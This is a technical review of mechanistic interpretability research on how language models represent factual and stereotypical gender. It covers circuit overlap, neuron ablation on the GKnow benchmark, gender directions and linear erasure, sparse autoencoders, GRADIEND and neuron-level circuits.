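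The measure that Gamboa and colleagues used has the same weakness. It comes from a benchmark of questions about two people, such as which of them is bad at something. The questions don't give enough information to decide, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is

$$s=(1-\text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2\,n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}}-1\right)$$

where $n_{\text{named}}$ counts the answers that name either person and $n_{\text{biased}}$ counts those that follow the stereotype. A model that answered at random would follow the stereotype in half of the answers that name someone, so the bracket would be zero. It would seem completely unbiased.

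Tests of reading and arithmetic would detect a model that had collapsed. However, a model that lost only its knowledge of gender could pass those tests and get a better bias score. To detect that loss, a benchmark has to include questions whose correct answers depend on gender.

### The prompts in GKnow

Veloso and Schütze built GKnow for this purpose. The full benchmark has 91,490 prompts, of which they used 6,992. Each prompt contains one of five clues to gender, and the model has to predict one of the other four, which gives 20 combinations. The clues are a pronoun, a stated gender such as "woman", a name, a noun with a factual gender, and a noun or adjective with a stereotypical gender. A prompt counts as stereotypical if either the clue or the prediction is stereotypical, and as factual otherwise.

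For the main analysis, they used only prompts that ask for a pronoun or a gender word, because the models gave very low probabilities to the expected answers for the rest. These are examples of the eight combinations:

| Clue | The model predicts a pronoun | The model predicts a gender word |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | – | She identifies as [female] |
| Stated gender | The woman is nice, isn't [she] | – |
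| Name | Mary is nice, isn't [she] | Mary identifies as [female] |
| Factual noun | The sister is nice, isn't [she] | The sister identifies as [female] |
| Stereotype | The nurse is nice, isn't [she] | The nurse identifies as [female] |

### Do facts and stereotypes use the same circuits?

A circuit is a part of the network that can do a task without the rest. Veloso and Schütze describe it as a set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. To find one, they paired each prompt with one about the opposite gender and scored every connection using a combination of attribution patching and integrated gradients. They then added connections 10,000 at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, until the circuit reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour on the task. Each step added less than 1% of the connections in either model, Llama 3.1 8B or Olmo 7B.

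They first measured overlap, the connections that two circuits share as a fraction of all the connections in either. In Llama, the pronoun circuits for "sister" and "nurse" overlap by 0.46, compared with 0.57 to 0.67 between the factual pronoun circuits, so the stereotype circuit is somewhat distinct. For gender words, though, the "sister" and "nurse" circuits overlap by 0.42, while the "sister" and "she" circuits, which are both factual, overlap by only 0.16. The two stereotype circuits, one for pronouns and one for gender words, overlap by 0.11. So the type of clue and the type of answer seem to matter more than whether the clue is a fact or a stereotype. Differences in size may explain part of this, since a circuit with 20,000 connections can't overlap by more than 0.2 with one that has 100,000.

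The second measure, cross-task faithfulness, is how fully a circuit for one task can reproduce the model's behaviour on another. The table shows the results for pronouns in Llama. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces all of the behaviour.

| Clue in the prompt | Circuit for the same clue | Circuit for stereotypes | Circuit for factual nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated gender | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
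| Name | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Factual noun | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Stereotype | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

On factual prompts, the stereotype circuit works about as well as the circuits found for those facts. Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are "severely entangled". The factual circuits do less well on stereotype prompts, reproducing only 0.55 to 0.75 of the behaviour. This may be because "nurse" requires everything that "sister" does, plus some connections that link the job to women. If so, a developer could in principle remove only those extra connections. Alternatively, the stereotype circuit may just contain more connections overall. The difference is smaller in Olmo, where the factual circuits reproduce 0.84 to 0.91 of the behaviour.

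A circuit found for one task can reproduce the model's behaviour on another task better than that task's own circuit does. The circuit for stereotypical gender words reproduces all of the behaviour on prompts like "She identifies as", while the circuit found for those prompts reproduces 91% of it. Veloso and Schütze point out that the definition of faithfulness allows this.

These circuits treat a whole MLP layer as one component, so two circuits could share a layer but use different neurons in it. To check this, the researchers used integrated gradients to rank individual neurons and compared the top 100 for each type of prompt.

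| Types of prompt compared | Shared neurons, Llama | Shared neurons, Olmo |
|---|---|---|
| "Sister" and "nurse", both predicting a pronoun | 70 | 84 |
| "Sister" and "nurse", both predicting a gender word | 57 | 76 |
| "Nurse" predicting a pronoun and "nurse" predicting a gender word | 9 | 22 |

In Llama, 9 of the top 100 neurons appear in both lists for "nurse". We would expect more overlap if the model had a general set of neurons for stereotypes. The neurons that matter seem to depend mostly on which word the model has to produce. This makes sense for neurons near the output, which could make "she" more likely regardless of what in the prompt suggests a woman. The paper's ten example neurons are all in the last nine of the models' 32 layers.

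### Switching the neurons off

For the ablation test, Veloso and Schütze selected neurons as a developer trying to remove bias might. They ranked neurons by their contribution to gender words on stereotype prompts, then set the top 10 or 50 to zero. The table shows the results for the top 50. The percentages seem to be shares among three candidate words. They add up to 100, although the models' raw probabilities for the expected words were often much lower. The neutral word is "they" or "person".

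| Model and prompts | Expected word | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotypes | 67.7% → 47.0% | 28.9% → 23.8% | 3.4% → 29.2% |
| Llama, facts | 91.5% → 79.9% | 7.2% → 12.4% | 1.3% → 7.8% |
| Olmo, stereotypes | 63.7% → 56.3% | 26.6% → 31.1% | 9.7% → 12.6% |
| Olmo, facts | 90.1% → 82.8% | 8.0% → 13.5% | 2.0% → 3.7% |

Switching off these neurons made Llama less likely to choose the stereotypical word, but also worse at facts. It had preferred the correct word on every factual prompt, and afterwards it preferred another word on about one in ten. Switching off 50 random neurons had almost no effect, so the damage comes from these particular neurons.

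The ablation lowers the expected word's share more for stereotypes than for facts, but it lowers the ratio between the two genders more for facts. The first result might suggest that the neurons are at least partly specific to stereotypes, while the second points the other way. On factual prompts, the ratio of Llama's average share for the correct gender to its average share for the wrong one fell from 12.8 to 6.5. On stereotype prompts, the ratio of the stereotypical gender to the opposite one fell only from 2.3 to 2.0. (These are ratios of averages, so they are rough.) Most of the share that the stereotypical word lost went to the neutral word.

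A shift towards "they" is a good result if the prompt doesn't give the nurse's gender, but some of the shift may come from damage to the model's grammar. About half of GKnow's pronoun templates end in "isn't" or "doesn't", and "The nurse is nice, isn't they" isn't standard English. In a related test on Olmo, the researchers switched off only the top five neurons and looked at the ten most likely next tokens after each stereotype prompt that calls for a pronoun. Personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130 and verbs in their base form rose from 232 to 344, so the model had become worse at predicting the right kind of word.

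They repeated the ablation on DiFair, a benchmark by other researchers that separates sentences with a clue to gender from those without one. It measures the gap in probability between the most likely masculine and feminine words. With 50 neurons turned off, the gap in Llama fell from 6.5 to 2.2 points in sentences without a clue and from 45.6 to 15.3 in sentences with one. Both gaps shrank by about two thirds, as we would expect if the neurons strengthen the model's preference for one gender whether or not the sentence contains a clue.

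Judged only by the stereotype prompts, the model would seem less biased. Llama's share of stereotypical answers on StereoSet also fell, from 65.3% to 62.6%, although a change that small could be due to chance. Neither result would have revealed the errors on "sister".

The size of the damage depends on how the researcher switches the neurons off. When Veloso and Schütze set the same 50 neurons to their average activation instead of zero, the correct word's share on factual prompts fell by only 3.3 points in Llama. In Olmo it fell by 32.5 points, to 57.5%, more than twice the drop on stereotype prompts. The correct word's share on factual prompts fell in both models with both methods, so the main conclusion holds, but it would be hard to predict how much damage an edit will do to a new model.

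### A neuron that both kinds of prompt use

Neuron 8077 in layer 31, the last layer of Olmo, is an example of a shared neuron. According to the logit lens, it promotes "spokesman", "handsome" and "Brothers" and suppresses "she", "her", "herself" and "woman". GKnow tests pronoun prediction with four types of clue, including factual nouns and stereotypes, and the neuron ranks as important for all four. It also matters when the model predicts a factual noun, such as "mother", from a name.

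Olmo's MLP is gated, so a negative activation would make this neuron raise "she" instead of suppressing it. Switching it off might therefore remove a push towards "he" after "pilot", but also after "brother". Veloso and Schütze don't report an ablation of this neuron alone, so we don't know how large that push is. Their criterion for an interpretable neuron is also loose, since only one of the ten tokens that the neuron promotes or suppresses most has to be related to gender. Another neuron on their list promotes "they", "he" and "she", so it looks more like a pronoun neuron than a gender neuron.

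### Can an edit spare the facts?

Veloso and Schütze tested whether switching off only the neurons specific to stereotypes would reduce bias in Llama. They chose neurons that ranked highly for stereotypical gender words but not for the other types of prompt. Switching off 50 of these neurons didn't harm the model's handling of facts, but it didn't reduce the bias either. The share of the stereotypical word rose from 67.7% to 68.0%, and the model's preferred answer didn't change on any prompt.

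This is evidence that the shared neurons account for most of the effect, but the selection was crude because it excluded any neuron that appeared on another list, even one that contributed far more to stereotypes than to facts. A finer method would rank neurons by the difference between their effects on "nurse" and on "sister". The link between nurses and women could also be spread over many early neurons, each with too small an effect to rank highly. Switching off a few of those would change little, even if the whole group carried only the stereotype.

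The GKnow results also don't show that Yu and Ananiadou's edit damages a model's knowledge of factual gender, because Veloso and Schütze chose their neurons differently. A developer could easily check by adding factual prompts such as "The sister said that" to the last step of the editing method, which already tests how each candidate neuron affects arithmetic. If no candidates reduced bias without harming performance on those prompts, that would be stronger evidence of entanglement than the current results.

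Other researchers have designed methods to remove stereotypes while keeping factual gender. Limisiewicz and Mareček used probes to separate the two signals in 2022, and they pursued the same aim with Musil in the 2025 paper *Dual Debiasing*. Veloso and Schütze tested only neuron ablation on GKnow, so their warning about ablation doesn't extend to these methods.

How well the two signals can be separated depends on how the model represents and uses them. Suppose factual and stereotypical gender lie along two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6. Deleting the stereotype direction removes the stereotype signal, but it also reduces the factual signal to $1-0.6^2=0.64$ of its strength. Deleting only the part of the stereotype direction that is perpendicular to the factual direction would preserve the factual signal. But if "nurse" lies one unit along the stereotype direction, it would still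 measure 0.6 along the factual direction after this edit. The model would therefore remain just as biased unless later layers also use the deleted part to choose pronouns.

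## Is a single neuron the right place to look for gender?

Developers can delete a gender direction from a model's activations without knowing which neurons contribute to it. If that works, a single neuron may be the wrong unit to look for. Researchers also study features that a second network learns from the model's activations. A neuron needs no labels or extra training because it is already part of the model. Researchers have to construct directions and learned features, so these can reflect the researchers' choices as well as the model.

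### A clear direction made of weak neurons

Suppose 100 neurons are each slightly more active on women than on men. For each neuron, the two averages differ by 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so d is 0.5. A cut-off on one of these neurons would classify about 60% of people correctly, and few researchers would call it a gender neuron. Now add the neurons up with a weight of 0.1 each:

$$s=0.1\,(a_1+a_2+\dots+a_{100})$$

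The squares of the weights add up to 1, so this is a direction of length 1, and each neuron accounts for 1% of its squared length. The differences between women and men add up, while independent noise partly cancels:

$$\Delta_s=100\times0.1\times0.5=5,\qquad \sigma_s=\sqrt{100\times0.1^2}=1$$

The sum therefore has a d of 5, and a cut-off on the sum would classify 99.4% of people correctly. But ablating any one neuron lowers the difference only from 5 to 4.95. A researcher who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that this layer has almost nothing to do with gender.

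The example assumes the noise is independent across neurons. If every pair of neurons had a correlation of 0.1 within each gender, the standard deviation of the sum would rise to 3.3 and accuracy would fall to 78%.

A direction fitted to the data should separate women from men at least as well as the best neuron, because a single neuron is also a direction, with all the weight on that neuron. A direction's high score is therefore no evidence against a gender neuron, and we have to look at how the direction's weight is distributed across neurons.

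### Gender directions in word embeddings

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for gender in word embeddings that gave each word one fixed vector. (This was a separate study from their later one on the interpretability illusion.) As An, Baumler and colleagues explain in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025), the method takes pairs such as "she" and "he" and computes the difference between their vectors. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If $g$ is that direction, with length 1, a developer can delete it from any vector $x$:

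$$x'=x-(x\cdot g)\,g$$

A classifier may still be able to predict gender from what is left. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) describes an earlier method, INLP, that addresses this by training a linear classifier to predict gender, removing the information the classifier used, and then training another. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the repeated training with a formula. It changes the vectors so that their average is the same for women and men. A logistic regression trained on the changed vectors can then predict gender no better than if it ignored them.

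This guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose half the women are at 1 on some axis and half at −1, while all the men are at 0. Both averages are 0, so a logistic regression learns nothing about gender. But two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value, which is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. So a later layer could recover gender even after a perfect linear erasure.

Erasing gender from a model's vectors also doesn't guarantee the least biased output. Drechsel and Herbold ranked debiasing methods on two tests of gender bias and averaged the ranks over seven models, with higher scores being better. LEACE scored 0.36, the older INLP 0.67 and the unmodified models 0.17.

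### The gender of first names

An and colleagues applied the 2016 method to four recent models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Word vectors in these models change with context, so the researchers averaged the vector for each gendered word over 6,000 Wikipedia sentences. They used nine pairs of words, leaving out "Mary" and "John" so they could test the direction on names. The main direction accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation in the differences between paired vectors, compared with 18% for pairs of random words. So the pairs share a gender direction, but most of the variation in their differences is in other directions.

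One test of the gender direction used classifiers to predict the usual gender of 470 first names. In Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier that used the whole vector for a name was right 75.5% of the time, and one that used only the name's position along the gender direction was right 75.2% of the time. The single number did better than the whole vector in OLMo 7B (80.6% against 76.6%) and worse in Mistral 7B (67.8% against 74.0%). Random directions gave 47% to 56%. The comparison with the whole vector slightly favors the gender direction, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can easily overfit when it trains on only about 330 names.

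A name's position along the direction also correlates with the share of people with that name who are female, according to US records. The correlation was 0.65 in Llama and 0.40 in Mistral. When the researchers asked the models whether a person with a given name was male or female, the answers correlated more strongly with the same records, at 0.87 and 0.91. The models therefore seem to have information about names that the direction doesn't capture, although the researchers measured the positions and the answers in different contexts.

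Occupations move names along the same direction. The sentence "Jody is a nurse" moves the vector for "Jody" towards the female end, and stereotypically male jobs move it the other way. The shift is largest for names that both women and men use. The researchers built the direction from words like "she" and "he", so this result fits Veloso and Schütze's finding that factual and stereotypical gender share much of the same mechanism.

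It would be useful if developers could detect a biased model by looking at this direction. An and colleagues tested this by putting the 470 names into the same biographies (270 for each of 28 occupations) and asking the models for the person's job. The table gives two correlations for Llama. The first is between how female a name is and Llama's success at naming the right job. The second is between the name's position along the gender direction and the probability of the right job. Positive numbers indicate an advantage for female names.

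| Occupation | Bias in the answers | Link with the gender direction |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Professor | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Accountant | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Llama's answers show more bias about nurses than about professors, but the direction alone would suggest far more bias about professors. Across all 28 occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral, so the direction is informative but unreliable for any particular job.

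These results also don't show that the models use the gender direction. Swapping one name for another changes the whole vector, including any information about ethnicity or how common the name is. To isolate gender, the researchers would have had to keep the name and move its vector only along the gender direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Finding a gender direction requires deciding in advance to look for gender, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions without labels. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder instead has a middle layer much larger than the layers of the model it is applied to. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 numbers, and a typical sparse autoencoder for it might have 32,768 features.

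Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and save its activations. The autoencoder turns each activation vector $x$ into feature activations $f$, and then $f$ back into an estimate $\hat x$:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{pre}}$$

In the classic version, training adjusts the weights to minimise

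$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from a few features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Its length has to stay fixed, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. After training, researchers label the features much as they label neurons.

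If gender lay along the direction made of 100 weak neurons, an autoencoder trained on those neurons could represent it as one feature. But the autoencoder's penalty on total activation can split up a concept that the model keeps whole. Suppose the vector for "actress" is the sum of a "woman" direction and an "actor" direction, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Using a feature for each gives a total activation of 2. A single "actress" feature, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the vector just as well with a total of 1.41. Training may therefore produce an "actress" feature and leave the "woman" feature inactive on that word. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't represent actresses as women, even though the gap comes from the autoencoder.

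Drechsel and Herbold also point out that a gender feature may not appear at all. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), learned features are only one way to decompose a model's activity. Two autoencoders could divide gender differently and both reconstruct the activations well, so finding a feature for "woman" in one doesn't show how the model itself represents women.

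### Is male the default in Gemma?

A short forum post, *Micro-experiment*, used learned features to study gender in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Its author gave the model the prompts "John was a young" and "Mary was a young", and the most likely next words were "man" and "woman". For each prompt, the author used Neuronpedia to build an attribution graph, a map of how much each feature contributes to other features and to the output.

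Gender features supplied 73.8% of the measured activation behind "woman" but only 28.8% of that behind "man". The rest came from features for concepts such as "young" and people in general. These figures count only features that contributed at least 1.0 to the output and exclude the part of the model's activity that the learned features don't explain.

Steering was asymmetric too. Applying a factor of −0.1 to the female features was enough to change "woman" to "man", but applying −0.5 or −1 to the male features didn't produce a female word. The author concludes that Gemma treats people as male unless female features are active.

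A default toward "man" would produce this asymmetry. Suppose the logit for "man" starts 2 higher than the logit for "woman", male features add 1 to this lead after "John", and female features subtract 4 from it after "Mary". "Man" then leads by 3 after "John" and trails by 2 after "Mary". Without the female features, "man" would lead by 2 after "Mary". But even if we reversed the male features, so that they subtracted 1 instead of adding it, "man" would still lead by 1 after "John".

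This reading agrees with evidence from much older LSTMs, where Jumelet and colleagues found a preference for "he" in the bias terms. If this reading is right, researchers may not find a "man" neuron as important as the "woman" neuron, even in a model that handles both genders well.

The experiment covers only one model and two sentences, though, and the author doubts whether the percentage is the best measure. "Young man" may simply be a more common phrase than "young woman", in which case the default would be specific to that phrase and not apply to people in general. Testing names such as "Jordan" and prompts without "young" would help separate these explanations. The steering also had odd effects. Strengthening the male features by a factor of 0.5 made the model describe John as a young, energetic cat. The author also tried German, French and Spanish, but later advised ignoring those results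 because of problems with the sentences.

### A gender neuron outside the model

Drechsel and Herbold's method, GRADIEND, has a single gender neuron, but it is in a network separate from the language model. They trained this network using sentences like "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", where the name determines the missing pronoun. For each sentence, they computed two gradients, which show how training would change the language model's weights to make a given word more likely. In this example, $\nabla_+$ is the gradient for the correct pronoun, "she", and $\nabla_-$ is the gradient for "he".

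The separate network compresses the first gradient into one number $h$, and uses $h$ to predict the difference between the two gradients:

$$h=\tanh(w_e\cdot\nabla_+ + b_e),\qquad \nabla_+-\nabla_-\approx h\,w_d+b_d$$

The number $h$ is the gender neuron. If the model has $n$ weights, then $w_e$, $w_d$ and $b_d$ are lists of $n$ numbers each, so for a model with 3 billion weights, the network around this neuron has about 9 billion parameters.

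In seven models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, $h$ was usually close to 1 for one gender and −1 for the other. Its correlation with gender was between 0.91 and 1.00. When the researchers included words unrelated to gender, for which $h$ should be 0, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.98.

$h$ is a single number because Drechsel and Herbold designed the network that way, so finding one gender neuron isn't evidence that the language models keep gender on one neuron. The network's inputs are gradients for weights in every layer of the language model, except the part that makes the final prediction. The method would produce one gender neuron whether the language model used one neuron for gender or 100,000.

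The high correlations are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers had to specify that the missing word was "she" to compute $\nabla_+$, and $h$ then indicates which pronoun they specified. A network might recover the pronoun from the gradient even if the language model had not learned that Alice is usually a woman's name. Running the method on a model with random weights would show how much of the correlation comes from what the model has learned.

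GRADIEND is more convincing as a way to edit models. The researchers added a multiple of $h\,w_d+b_d$ to the model's weights, tried 240 combinations of $h$ and step size, and kept the one that best balanced "he" and "she" without damaging the model's predictions. On the ranking where LEACE scored 0.36, the chosen edit scored 0.46, the best of any single method that changes the weights. Combining it with INLP scored 0.88, the best overall.

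The list $w_d$ could also help locate gender inside the model. A researcher could calculate what share of the list's squared length comes from the entries for each neuron's input and output weights. In the smaller BERT model, one neuron has about 1,500 of roughly 110 million weights, so an even spread would give it about 0.0014%. A share of 10% would be a good reason to test that neuron.

### Do learned features beat neurons?

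Searching for gender neurons would make little sense if features from sparse autoencoders matched a model's concepts better than neurons do. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared several kinds of units by swapping their values between prompts. For example, if a method has found the units that carry a city's continent, replacing their values in a prompt about Paris with those from a prompt about Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Asia without changing its answer about the language spoken there.

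The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the expected answer after such a swap, averaged over layers. The trained directions come from a method that uses labelled examples to find the best ones for each variable. For the hidden dimensions and autoencoder features, the researchers trained a mask to select which ones to swap. In the last column, they swapped the whole vector.

| Variable | Trained directions | Hidden dimensions | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
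|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| Country of a city | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| Language of a city | 63% | 58% | 55% | 47% |
| Position of the right answer | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Carrying the one in a sum | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

Autoencoder features did worse than the model's own dimensions on all five variables. Trained directions did best, as expected, because the method can choose any direction and learns from labels. This is evidence against the claim that autoencoder features are a better unit than the model's own dimensions, but it isn't evidence against using directions.

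The table provides little evidence about single gender neurons, because none of the tasks involves gender and the dimensions come from the residual stream, not from MLP neurons. The mask could also select many dimensions at once. A random-basis test would show whether the original dimensions are special or whether any large set would work.

Arora and colleagues gave MLP neurons a fairer test in a study of verb agreement. They argue that neurons looked like a poor unit of analysis partly because earlier studies had tested the MLP's output instead. For each of four sentence types, such as "The secretaries near the cars have", they chose units using 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 others.

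They measured how well a set of units $C$ accounts for the model's preference $m$ for the right verb form:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all})-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the preference when only the units in $C$ keep their normal values, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when none do. If the preference for "have" is 4 in the full model, 0 without any of the units, and 3.8 with only $C$, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ablated $C$ and left everything else unchanged. If the preference then disappears, the other units cannot make up for the loss of $C$.

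The roughly 200 neurons that preserve verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B also did almost perfectly on this second test. Circuits chosen with integrated gradients needed somewhat more neurons than autoencoder features, but choosing the neurons with RelP closed the gap. Results were similar for the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Using neurons also avoids a problem with autoencoders, which never reconstruct the activations exactly. The researchers had to let the autoencoder circuits include the leftover error as an extra unit.

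The second test matters for gender because redundancy is one of the main explanations for the null result in Pythia. For verb agreement, the backup copies seem to be within the 200 neurons rather than among the other 459,000 or so. The number of different neurons may be below 200, since the researchers count a neuron separately at each token position. For instance, neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears at three positions in one of their circuits.

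A neuron can matter in such a circuit without representing just one concept. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 is easy to interpret because it is active on plural nouns in several languages. But neuron 11158 in layer 30, the highest-scoring neuron at the last position before the verb, has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative activations on various Russian nouns and pronouns, so a researcher looking for a neuron that represents only "singular" might have rejected it.

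For some concepts, a much smaller group of neurons is enough to change the output. Arora and colleagues asked Llama to name the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The "Texas" group had only two neurons, and suppressing them made the model name the capitals of other states. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention from a range of −4 to 4 times the normal activation, so the usual caution about steering applies.

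These findings are compatible with gender being a direction. If most of a direction's weight is on 200 neurons, ablating those neurons would remove most of the direction. They are then a good place to look for gender, even if no single one of them would qualify as a gender neuron.
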